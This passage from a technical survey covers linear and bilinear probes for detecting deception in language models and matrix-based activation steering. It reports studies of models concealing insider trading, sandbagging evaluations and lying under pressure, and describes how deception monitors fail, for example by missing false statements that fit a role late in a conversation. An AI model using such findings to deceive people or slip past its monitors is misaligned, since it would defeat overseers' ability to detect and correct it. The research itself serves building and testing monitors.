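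Some judgements that depend on two features do not cause this problem. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used examples in which a reply is sycophantic if it agrees with a user's false claim, but candid if it agrees with a true one. Agreements with true claims make up 29% of the candid examples, so a probe that has learned only to detect agreement will misjudge them. A linear probe can handle all these cases by subtracting the truth of the claim from agreement. With +1 and −1 as before, the result is 2 for agreeing with a false claim, and 0 for agreeing with a true claim or correcting a false one. The truth of the reply, however, is the product of the two features, since a true reply either accepts a true claim or rejects a false one.

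### How well deception probes transfer

Most recent work on deception probes builds on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. In both cases they supplied the same true statement as its reply, such as one beginning "The blue whale is the…", but cut the last five tokens so that the statement could still turn out true or false. They trained the probe to distinguish the two instructions using only the hidden states of the reply, because the instruction itself contains the word "honest" or "deceptive".

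The usual measure of success is the AUC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive reply higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that always ranks them backwards scores 0. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report that the original probe scored above 0.96 on tests in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on an evaluation (sandbagging). But it also sometimes flagged completely honest replies.

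This method estimates the direction from a single noun, because every pair compares "a deceptive person" with "an honest person". One noun is enough if "deceptive" adds the same vector to every noun, as the additive account holds. But if "deceptive" is an operator, the change it makes can depend on the noun, so the direction may not work for a deceptive report or a deceptive calm.

Natarajan and colleagues tested the method on ten datasets with Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller model than the 70-billion-parameter Llama used in the original study. Several of the datasets come from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. They also trained probes with instructions written for 16 specific types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure.

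| Dataset | AUC of default probe | AUC of best targeted probe |
|---|---|---|
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, doubling down | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Convincing game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Average of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The targeted scores are too optimistic because Natarajan and colleagues picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. When they chose one probe in advance for all ten datasets, it averaged only 0.721. Still, chance doesn't fully explain which probe did best on each dataset. When they repeatedly split each dataset in half, the best targeted probe on one half was also the best on the other 45% of the time, compared with about 6% expected by chance. On invented scenarios for each of the 16 types, the probe written for that type beat the default for 12 types and ranked among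 the top three for eight.

The wording of the instruction accounted for 71% of the variation in performance across 2,000 probes. The choice of layer and the set of facts accounted for less than 3% each. If the probes had found one general direction for deception, the wording shouldn't have mattered so much. But fewer than 16 directions would be enough for the 16 types of deception, because the scores of six probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, had an average correlation of 0.85 with one another.

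*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares lies that Llama-3.1-70B told on instruction with lies it told because the scenario gave it an incentive. The directions for the two settings had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, where chance would give about 0.01. They therefore share a component, but even for fabrication, one direction accounts for only about 27% of the other's squared length.

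Probes trained on spontaneous lies classified instructed ones with 98% accuracy. Probes trained on instructed lies classified spontaneous ones with at most 89% accuracy, close to the 93% for probes trained and tested on spontaneous lies. They did much worse when they also had to identify the kind of lie, recognising only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions. Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies leave subtler traces, so a probe trained on them has to learn something more general. Deployed models usually deceive without being instructed to, so monitoring depends on the weaker direction of transfer, from instructed to spontaneous lies.

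### Operator, several concepts or poor data?

Deception probes could fail on new datasets because "deceptive" works like "good" in the poison example, because it covers several distinct concepts, or because the probe learned the wrong thing from its training data. Training one linear probe on a varied mixture of datasets would help to tell these apart. If the original data were poor, the mixture should fix the problem. If "deceptive" covers distinct concepts, the single probe would also be fairly accurate, because it can add up their directions, as the harm probe does for health and reputation. If "deceptive" is an operator that reverses sign, the single probe would stay inaccurate however many examples it had, even though separate probes and a bilinear probe would work well.

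Much of the evidence points to poor data. Natarajan and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on part of each of ten datasets and tested it on the rest of that dataset. The AUC was at least 0.993 on nine of them. The information was there in linear form, but the default probe had learned a different direction. This doesn't rule out a sign reversal between datasets, because each of these probes was trained and tested on a single dataset.

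Yoo and Skapars (2026) give more direct evidence in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained probes on role-play scenarios in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on three other datasets, where the AUC ranged from 0.606 for sandbagging to 0.874 for denying insider trading when questioned. They then split the training data's hidden states into 100 principal components, the directions along which the states vary most, and searched for the components that transferred best. With 14 components on average, a probe trained only on role-play reached 0.832 on sandbagging, compared with 0.869 for a probe trained on the sandbagging data itself.

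The search used labelled examples from the new datasets, so it shows what is possible but isn't a method for unseen cases. It also chose different components for each dataset. But the probe's weights came from role-play alone, so if every sign of deception had reversed between role-play and sandbagging, no choice of components would have worked. Yoo and Skapars conclude that the full probe mixes a general signal with surface features of the training scenarios. They also had another language model describe the components and pick those that sounded general, which closed 78% of the gap on an insider-trading dataset but only 25% on sandbagging.

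*Rift* (2026) reports much better transfer. A probe trained only on English lies had an average AUC of 1.000 on lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, and a detector built on one family of models also worked on two others. But a change of language doesn't necessarily change the kind of lie, so the language result is compatible with the failures to transfer between kinds of lie. Checks for the effect of text length across model families gave mixed results.

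The best hint of a sign reversal is the default probe's 0.374 on the known-facts dataset. A value below 0.5 means that lies tended to score lower than honest replies. In one example from Natarajan and colleagues, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems with the 737 MAX before the crashes. The default probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive, while the probe for overt lies correctly rated it as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. If so, its score depends on the product of truthfulness and role. But the probe for overt lies was also linear and got the right answer, so the problem may be what the default probe learned rather than how the model represents deception.

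Overall, the failures look mostly like poor training data combined with several related kinds of deception. They don't yet require an operator.

### Directions that reverse during a conversation

Scores along a direction can reverse sign within a single conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Google DeepMind researchers found a "factuality" direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. After they told the model that it was opposite day and gave it a few examples of reversed answers, false answers scored higher on this direction than true ones. An "ethics" direction reversed in the same way.

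The answer the model should give is the product of two variables, what is true and whether it is opposite day. The earlier direction had probably tracked this expected answer, which normally matches the true one. So the researchers added opposite-day examples to the training data and found a direction that separated true from false answers in both conditions. The poison problem has the same remedy, which is to include both poisons and foods in the training set.

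The improved direction wasn't reliable in other conversations. When the researchers replayed one about the model's consciousness and another in which the model ends up describing itself as a god, the direction still worked for general science questions but reversed for questions on the conversation's topic. When the model played both sides of an argument about its own consciousness, the scores swung back and forth as it switched sides. Science-fiction stories had much less effect. The reversals were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of the model and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter version.

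A lie detector that relies on such a direction could therefore miss false statements that fit a role. Checking it with general questions wouldn't reveal the fault, because their scores don't change. The checks need questions about the current topic, asked at several points in a long conversation. A bilinear probe might not help, since the reversal seems to depend on the role and the topic together as well as on the truth of the answer. But the study used only a few conversations, and it didn't establish whether the model uses these directions when it answers.

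### Reading who does what to whom

A high deception score for a conversation between two people doesn't show which of them is lying. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) tried to read whole statements from a model's hidden states instead. For a text like "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru", their method should return LivesIn(Alice, Laos) and LivesIn(Bob, Peru).

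It works in two steps. Linear probes first find the names, countries, occupations and foods at individual tokens. The method then matches each country, occupation or food to the name with the highest binding score,

d(x, y) = xᵀUS²Uᵀy

where x and y are the hidden states of the two tokens. The columns of U are about 50 directions out of 5,120, and S sets their weights. This is a bilinear probe applied to two tokens instead of one.

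Feng and colleagues computed the matrix from the model's derivatives, because fitting it to labelled pairs would have captured only the kinds of variation in those pairs. They first erased the information about who lives where by moving the hidden states of the two names to their midpoint and doing the same for the two countries. The model could then only guess between the countries. Next they computed how adding a small vector to a name and another to a country would jointly affect the probability of a correct answer. The second derivatives of this probability form the matrix from which they took U and S.

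With this matrix, the method recovered all six facts in 97% of simple texts about two people. With U replaced by 50 directions learned from examples, it never recovered all six. The method also transferred fairly well from simple sentences to stories and Spanish translations, recovering all six facts in 55% of the stories and 26% of the translations. It still got most of the individual facts right in both.

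The most useful result for monitoring comes from Feng and colleagues, who made a model give wrong answers about what it had read by putting "Always answer the opposite" before the simple texts. Asking the model directly then recovered all the facts only 7% of the time, but the probes still did so 98% of the time. This looks like the reverse of the opposite-day result. One difference is that these probes extract facts at the words that state them, while the factuality direction was used to classify the model's own answers.

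The method covers only two people and between 14 and 60 possible values for each kind of fact. With three people, the binding score didn't clearly separate the second from the third. A later study, *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), used texts in which objects move between boxes. Probes couldn't reliably read the full contents of the boxes from the final token's hidden state in Llama-3.1-70B, so a monitor would have to collect the facts at each mention and track the changes itself.

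To detect deception this way, a monitor would need to extract what someone asserted, who heard it and what is true according to the rest of the text, then look for conflicts. This approach suits a relation like "deceptive" better than a single score does. Feng and colleagues didn't build probes for any of these three pieces of information.

### Choosing a design

Someone building a monitor today has at least four options. The parameter counts below assume hidden states of 4,096 numbers.

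| Design | Data needed | Risk of overfitting | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear probe (4,097 parameters) | Least, but varied | Low, though it can learn surface cues | AUC near or below 0.5 for one kind of example |
| Ensemble of linear probes | A set for each kind of deception | Low for each probe, higher if one picks probes by their test scores | False alarms add up, and new kinds go unnoticed |
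| Noun-conditioned probe | Enough examples for each kind of noun | High for rare kinds | Errors when it misidentifies the noun |
| Bilinear probe (about 262,000 parameters with 64 squared terms) | Most | Highest | Good validation scores but worse results on new data |

An ensemble can solve the poison problem if it takes the highest of its probes' scores rather than their average. If one probe computes type + lethality − 1 and the other computes −type − lethality − 1, the higher score is 1 for both good things and −1 for both bad ones. The average is −1 for all four, because an average of linear probes is another linear probe. However, taking the highest score can produce more false alarms. If ten probes each wrongly flag 1% of honest replies, together they may flag up to 10%.

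A noun-conditioned probe uses a different vector for each kind of noun. In the example, it would use (0, 1) for poisons and (0, −1) for foods. It needs far fewer parameters than a full bilinear probe, and testing each kind of noun separately will show which kinds it gets wrong. But someone has to choose the kinds in advance, and nouns like "letter" fit two kinds.

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, trained several kinds of probe, including a bilinear one, to detect harmful requests using WildGuardMix, a collection of about 87,000 labelled examples. The bilinear probe multiplies the hidden state by a small matrix and adds up the squares of the results, much like (type + lethality)² in the example. On a scale of 0 to 100, its F1 score was higher than the linear probe's by 0.8 points for Gemma 3 27B, 0.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 1.5 for Llama 3.2 3B. For Qwen3 30B it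 was 0.7 points lower, although it had been 1.3 points higher on the validation examples.

The linear probes already scored between 83 and 89, so detecting most harmful requests in this collection doesn't seem to require a product that the model hasn't computed. Oldfield and colleagues also tried polynomial probes, which start with the linear score and add products of two, three or more coordinates only when the result is uncertain. These did slightly better than the linear probes on all four models and can take only a little more compute to run. But they didn't test small datasets, where they expect more overfitting. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found a similar problem with nonlinear probes, which recovered more information about which word a token came from, though part of the gain was memorisation.

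A sensible first step is therefore to train one linear probe on varied data and report its AUC for each kind of noun and each kind of deception. If the AUC falls below 0.5 for one kind and more varied training data doesn't raise it, a conditioned or bilinear probe is worth the extra data it needs.

### The missing plain noun

A fitted operator could also serve as a monitor by itself. It would predict the hidden state of "harmful chemical" from that of "chemical", and the monitor would check whether the state in the text is close to the prediction. But this requires the hidden state that the noun would have had without the qualifier, which running text rarely provides. An average over other texts that mention chemicals would lose the context. Deleting "harmful" and running the model again would give the right comparison, but this only works if the text contains the qualifier, and a model that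 deceives its user doesn't normally describe its own statements as deceptive.

Inverting the map doesn't solve this. If W has an inverse, every hidden state is the operator's output for some input, including the states of harmless chemicals. So the monitor would still need a way to tell whether the recovered input looked like a plain noun.

An operator may be more useful for simplifying a bilinear probe. If W − I has rank 8, the change it makes depends on only eight numbers computed from the noun's vector and lies along only eight directions. A bilinear probe that multiplies only those eight numbers by the components along those eight directions has 64 weights to learn, instead of millions. A few hundred labelled examples might then be enough to train it, although none of these studies tried this.

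## Using the result to steer a model

A monitor only has to output a number, but steering has to produce a full new hidden state that later layers can use. A vector that points in roughly the right direction for both "chemical" and "rumour" will leave errors in both hidden states.

### Removing a direction is already a matrix operation

The simplest steering method adds the same vector, αv, to every hidden state, where α sets the strength.

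Removing a direction works differently. Let r be a vector of length 1, so that r·h measures how far h extends along r. Taking that part away gives

h − r(r·h) = (I − rrᵀ)h

Mathematicians call this a projection. The displacement, −r(r·h), is zero for a state that doesn't extend along r and large for one that extends far along it. Anyone who removes a "direction" is therefore using the rank-one formula, with u = −r and w = r. Subtracting twice as much flips the direction:

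h − 2r(r·h) = (I − 2rrᵀ)h

This is a reflection, and Cho and colleagues used one to reverse the moral direction. Both interventions multiply the hidden state by a matrix, and adding a fixed vector can't reproduce either.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes two methods that use more general maps. MiMiC applies an affine map, Wh + b, chosen to give the states from one group of texts the same mean and covariance as the states from another group. LoReFT computes h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh). The rows of R are a few directions, and Rh lists how far h extends along each. LoReFT replaces those few numbers with Wh + b and leaves the rest of the state unchanged.

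LM-Steer, a method from 2024, works at the very end of the model. As Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, explain, it applies a linear map to the vectors that score possible next words. If e is the vector for one word, its score changes from h·e to

h·(e + εWe) = (h + εWᵀh)·e

so changing all the word vectors has the same effect as changing the last hidden state to h + εWᵀh. Since the method learns W from examples anyway, the transpose makes no practical difference, and we can write the intervention as h + εWh. The number ε sets the strength. Reversing its sign almost undoes the intervention when ε is small, because (I − εW)(I + εW) = I − ε²W².

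### Undoing "harmful"

Suppose a researcher wants to undo the word "harmful" to find out what it contributed to a model's answer. In the four-place example, "harmful chemical" is (2, 0, 2, 0) and the average displacement is (0, 0, 1, 1). Subtracting the average leaves (2, 0, 1, −1). Half the damage to health remains, and the damage to standing is now negative, as if the chemical improved reputations.

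The "harmful" operator is I + N, where N copies the physical value into damage to health and the social value into damage to standing. Its inverse is I − N, which subtracts what the operator added. Applying the inverse to "harmful chemical" gives (2, 0, 0, 0), the vector for "chemical" alone.

Applying the interventions to other states changes the comparison. The table adds the plain noun and an "acid" at (2, 0, 3, 0), which implies some damage to health even without a qualifier.

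| Intervention | "Harmful chemical" (2, 0, 2, 0) | "Chemical" (2, 0, 0, 0) | "Harmful acid" (2, 0, 5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 3, 0) |
| Subtract the average displacement | (2, 0, 1, −1) | (2, 0, −1, −1) | (2, 0, 4, −1) |
| Remove the average direction | (2, 0, 1, −1) | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 2.5, −2.5) |
| Flip the average direction | (2, 0, 0, −2) | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0, −5) |
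| Remove both kinds of damage | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 0) |
| Apply the inverse operator | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 0, −2, 0) | (2, 0, 3, 0) |

Only the inverse operator gives the right result for both nouns modified by "harmful", because it removes the damage that "harmful" added and keeps the damage that "acid" already had. But it makes the largest error on the plain "chemical", where there is nothing to undo. Someone using it would need to detect whether the qualifier is present, which a linear monitor could do.

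Most tokens in a text have nothing to do with chemicals or rumours, so their states have zeros in all four places. The operator, its inverse, the projections and the reflection all leave such a state unchanged, but subtraction turns it into (0, 0, −1, −1). Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, call such side effects collateral damage and measure them as the average squared change along features other than the target. A fixed vector can cause this damage at every token it is added to.

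Some qualifiers have no inverse. The "fake" operator from the earlier example sets the "damage to health" feature to zero, so it turns both (2, 0, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 0, 0) into (2, 0, 0, 0). No function, linear or not, can recover both states from that one result. The same is true of any projection other than the identity. A qualifier that shrinks a feature to a hundredth of its size has an inverse, but it multiplies any noise in the shrunken feature by a hundred.

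Even a perfect inverse applied at the noun may not remove the effect of "harmful" in a transformer, because later tokens can still attend directly to the hidden state of the "harmful" token.

### Where fixed vectors fail

Braun tested addition on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour, using Llama 2-7B-Chat. One set measures short-sightedness with questions such as whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. For each set, Braun took 250 questions, filled in first one answer and then the other, and recorded the hidden states in layer 13 of 32. The steering vector was the average difference between the hidden states for the two answers. Braun added it while the model answered 500 new questions, and counted how often the model's preference moved the wrong way.

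Steering was more reliable when a behaviour's individual differences pointed in similar directions and when the vector separated the two kinds of answer well. Braun concludes that adding a vector is too simple a method for many behaviours, whose representations may not be linear.

An operator would produce this pattern, since one vector can't fit displacements as different as those of "chemical" and "rumour". But noisy examples, or a behaviour label that covers several unrelated things, would also make the differences inconsistent. The experiments tested only steering by addition, so they don't show whether a matrix would have worked better on the unreliable behaviours.

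### Good detectors that steer backwards

A direction can also detect a concept well but steer the model the wrong way. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, studied the outputs of individual attention heads in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B, using five concepts, including truthfulness, short-sightedness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). To get each head's vector, they subtracted its average output for texts without the concept from its average for texts with it. They kept the heads whose vectors detected the concept well, usually with an AUC above 0.85, and steered each head separately at more than 40 strengths.

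Adding some of these vectors made the model show less of the concept, and subtracting them made it show more. One vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen had an AUC of 0.97, yet every increase in its strength lowered the wealth-seeking score. Torop and colleagues collected 45 such inverted vectors and 45 regular ones, three of each for every pairing of model and concept. They picked the strongest cases, so these counts don't measure how common inversion is.

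Torop and colleagues cite an earlier study by Tan and colleagues that found a milder problem. For some combinations of model, dataset and layer, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on 3% to 50% of examples. The inverted vectors, by contrast, steer the wrong way on average, so they can be corrected.

A thermostat illustrates how this could happen. Its sensor detects warmth well, but heating the sensor switches the radiators off and cools the room. A head that detects a concept might similarly feed into later components that suppress the concept. Torop and colleagues don't claim to have found the cause, but they found a sign of it. Steering along a regular vector made later heads that detect the concept respond more strongly, while steering along an inverted vector made them respond less. The average response of these later heads could be used to distinguish the two kinds of vector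 with 82% accuracy, before the model had written a word.

They used this response to correct an established method, Inference-Time Intervention, which picks the heads that best detect a concept and steers them all in the same direction. Reversing the steering direction for heads with a negative response improved results in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%. In one of the exceptions, truthfulness in Qwen, the original method raised the score from 0.83 to 0.91, while the version with reversed signs reached only 0.86.

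A fitted operator could have the same fault, because regression doesn't account for what later layers do with the hidden states. A matrix that predicts the states well could still contain components that push the output the wrong way when applied alone.

### Do matrices beat addition?

Few studies compare the two on the same task, and those that do seldom use the kind of matrix the operator account requires.

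In *First-Order Steering* (October 2026), Kunda, Kurz and colleagues tested methods for making three models write with elaborate analogies, in bullet points, in archaic language, or in any combination of these. They applied each method at a single layer and used trained classifiers to check whether each answer had the intended style. Adding the average difference between examples with and without the style worked 27.4% of the time. An affine method, Linear-AcT, worked 30.3% of the time and beat addition on all three models, by 0.9 to 5.1 percentage points.

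This is a narrow win, and it has little bearing on "harmful". Linear-AcT multiplies each coordinate of the hidden state by its own number and then adds a constant, so it can't copy one coordinate into another. In the four-place example, plain nouns have zeros in both damage places, and multiplication leaves them at zero. Linear-AcT would therefore give "chemical" and "rumour" the same two damage values, just as addition does.

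The best method in the study added a fixed vector after all, but obtained it in another way. Kunda and colleagues first trained an adapter for each style, a set of low-rank matrices added to the model's weights. If s is the strength of the adapter, a hidden state changes by approximately

h(s) ≈ h(0) + s × (the rate of change of h at s = 0)

The rate of change is a vector that varies from prompt to prompt, so they averaged it over many prompts and added the average. The approximation gets worse the more the rate changes with s, and they trained correction terms for the adapters partly to limit this. The resulting vectors worked 46.4% of the time, or 42.6% without the correction terms.

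So a better vector gained 19 points over the usual one, while the affine map gained 3. But the corrected vectors' lead over the best rival method for each model varied widely, from 39.3 points on Qwen2.5-VL-3B to 3.3 on Mistral-7B and 0.7 on Gemma-4-E2B. The full adapters, applied in every layer, reached 79.9%. Some of their lead over the vectors probably comes from using more layers, so the gap doesn't measure how much performance is lost by replacing matrices with vectors.

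LM-Steer does have a matrix that mixes coordinates. Radevski and colleagues used it as a baseline when they asked Qwen3-8B to meet two requirements at once, such as answering in Spanish and in 10 to 50 words. LM-Steer met both requirements 18.1% of the time, compared with 1.6% for addition. On combinations that included a requirement the researchers had left out when training their own method, the rates were 13.4% for LM-Steer and 0.5% for addition.

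Both methods had broken the model's writing, so the matrix's large lead in these numbers is misleading. On a scale from 1 to 5, the answers that met the requirements scored 1.3 for quality with LM-Steer and 1.1 with addition. Writing the requirements into the prompt succeeded 90.7% of the time, with a quality of 4.9. Radevski and colleagues point out that LM-Steer was designed for softer preferences, such as sentiment, and is poorly suited to exact word counts. A test with "good" or "harmful" would be closer to its intended use.

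The most direct comparison of a full affine map with addition comes from image generation. In March 2026, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues wrote 2,300 pairs of similar prompts, one safe and one unsafe. In one pair, the safe prompt describes a student walking down a school hallway, and in the unsafe prompt the student trips there while others laugh. They used 90% of the pairs to learn maps from unsafe hidden states to safe ones in two image models, Z-Image and Infinity. They used another model to measure how many images were still unsafe on the remaining pairs. They also scored how well images for ordinary prompts matched their descriptions, with higher scores meaning a better match.

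| Intervention | Unsafe images, Z-Image | Match to ordinary prompts, Z-Image | Unsafe images, Infinity | Match to ordinary prompts, Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9% | 0.35 | 31.7% | 0.33 |
| Addition | 10.9% | 0.34 | 12.2% | 0.32 |
| Linear-AcT | 1.7% | 0.08 | 0.0% | 0.07 |
| Full affine map | 6.1% | 0.25 | 5.7% | 0.10 |
| Neural network | 9.1% | 0.34 | 2.6% | 0.08 |
| Neural network, trained to leave safe states alone | 7.0% | 0.33 | 2.2% | 0.18 |

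The affine maps removed more unsafe images than addition did, but they also spoiled ordinary images. At a score of 0.07, the output is essentially noise, so it is safe only because it has no recognizable content. Chrabąszcz and colleagues also tried applying the interventions only when a state resembled the unsafe examples. With this change, 4.8% of the specially trained network's images on Infinity were unsafe, with a match of 0.32. The affine map did not beat addition on both measures with any of the switches they tried.

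They take the results as evidence that safety has a nonlinear geometry. But they trained only the neural network, not the affine map, to leave safe states unchanged. Without that training, the network scored 0.08 on Infinity, slightly worse than the affine map. Much of the network's advantage on Infinity therefore seems to come from learning which states to leave unchanged.

Their invented two-dimensional examples have a similar gap. Chrabąszcz and colleagues compared only addition, Linear-AcT and the network on these examples, and did not try a full matrix. In one, a wide oval of points has to become a tall oval with the same centre. Addition does nothing, because the two averages are equal, and Linear-AcT squashes the oval into a thin strip. In another, four clusters sit at the corners of a square, and one diagonal pair has to move inwards while the other moves outwards. Only the network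 solved these two examples, but a full matrix could solve both, since it can rotate the oval, and it can stretch one diagonal of the square while shrinking the other. For corners at (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the matrix with rows (1.25, 0.75) and (0.75, 1.25) moves the first two out to (2, 2) and (−2, −2) and the others in to (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). The third example, in which a crescent has to become a round blob, does need a nonlinear map.

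*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* has an experiment that steers with a Jacobian. The paper computes a matrix J from the phrase "The Golden Gate" and applies it to the starting vectors x of a new text, replacing a middle-layer state h with

λh + (1 − λ)Jx

where λ sets how much of the original state remains. Given the opening "Here is a painting of the", the steered model continued with the Golden Gate Bridge. Asked to continue a sentence about visiting New York, it invented a Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge". There are only three such examples, with no comparison to addition. The output of J also lies mostly along a handful of directions, so Jx may point towards "Bridge" whatever the new text is, in much the same way as a fixed vector would.

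### Steering well and describing the model

If a matrix steered a model better than a vector, it would be useful to engineers, but this would not show that the model represents "harmful" as that matrix when it reads the word.

One reason is that a matrix always exists for a single state. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *The Safety Operator*, compare a model's hidden state before an MLP with and without a safety instruction in the prompt. If h is the state without the instruction and h + δ the state with it, they define the operator

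S = I + δhᵀ/‖h‖²

Multiplying S by h gives h + δ, because hᵀh equals ‖h‖² and cancels. The formula works for any change δ, including a random one. For "chemical", with δ = (0, 0, 2, 0), it produces a matrix that copies the physical value into damage to health, exactly as the "harmful" operator does. But the same matrix leaves "rumour" unchanged. Dherin and colleagues compute a new S for every request, so the fact that an S exists for each one doesn't show that the instruction acts as one fixed matrix across requests.

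They do put the operator to use. S stretches the space along one direction, by a factor of

λ = 1 + (δ·h)/‖h‖²

and they treat this λ as a dial for how strongly the instruction acts. They adjusted the instruction's starting vectors in Gemma 3 1B to raise λ on harmful requests and keep it near 1 on harmless ones. With the original handwritten instruction, the model complied with 13.8% of harmful requests and refused 19.6% of harmless ones. The best adjusted version lowered both figures by about 4 percentage points on new requests.

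λ can be exactly 1, the value that should mean no effect, even when a qualifier changes the hidden state. This happens with "chemical", whose displacement is at right angles to the noun, so δ·h is zero. Dherin and colleagues say that λ near 1 guarantees little change only if the states with and without the instruction are closely aligned, which they report was the case in practice. They changed the instruction and never multiplied a hidden state by a fixed matrix, and they left comparisons with other steering methods for later. Their improvement is therefore good evidence for the training goal, but they didn't test whether operators steer better than vectors.

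A matrix could also score better for a reason unrelated to kinds of harm. In the table of interventions, projecting out the average direction leaves the plain "chemical" unchanged, while subtracting the average displacement damages it. Both use the same single direction and make the same error on "harmful chemical". On a test with many plain nouns, the projection would score better because it has no effect when there is nothing to remove.

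Successful steering also doesn't identify a unique intervention. Braun computed vectors for the same behaviours from seven kinds of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but steered about equally well, so steering results alone couldn't show which of them, if any, matched the model's own representation. Matrices have far more free parameters than vectors, and two that differ only in how they treat existing damage would steer "chemical" and "rumour" identically.

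Training a matrix on the model's output makes the problem worse, because the training can settle on any change that produces the desired words, including one the model never makes when it processes "harmful". A stricter test is to fit W and b only on pairs of hidden states, with and without the qualifier, fix them before any steering, and then swap the map's predictions into held-out plain nouns. The researcher should compare this map with a vector and an output-trained matrix at the same layer and on the same tokens, tuning the strength of both on separate nouns. Nouns such as "letter", for which the operator and the average vector predict different amounts of damage, would be the most informative. If the output-trained matrix steered best but predicted the hidden states of "harmful letter" badly, it would be a better tool for engineers but would not support the operator account.
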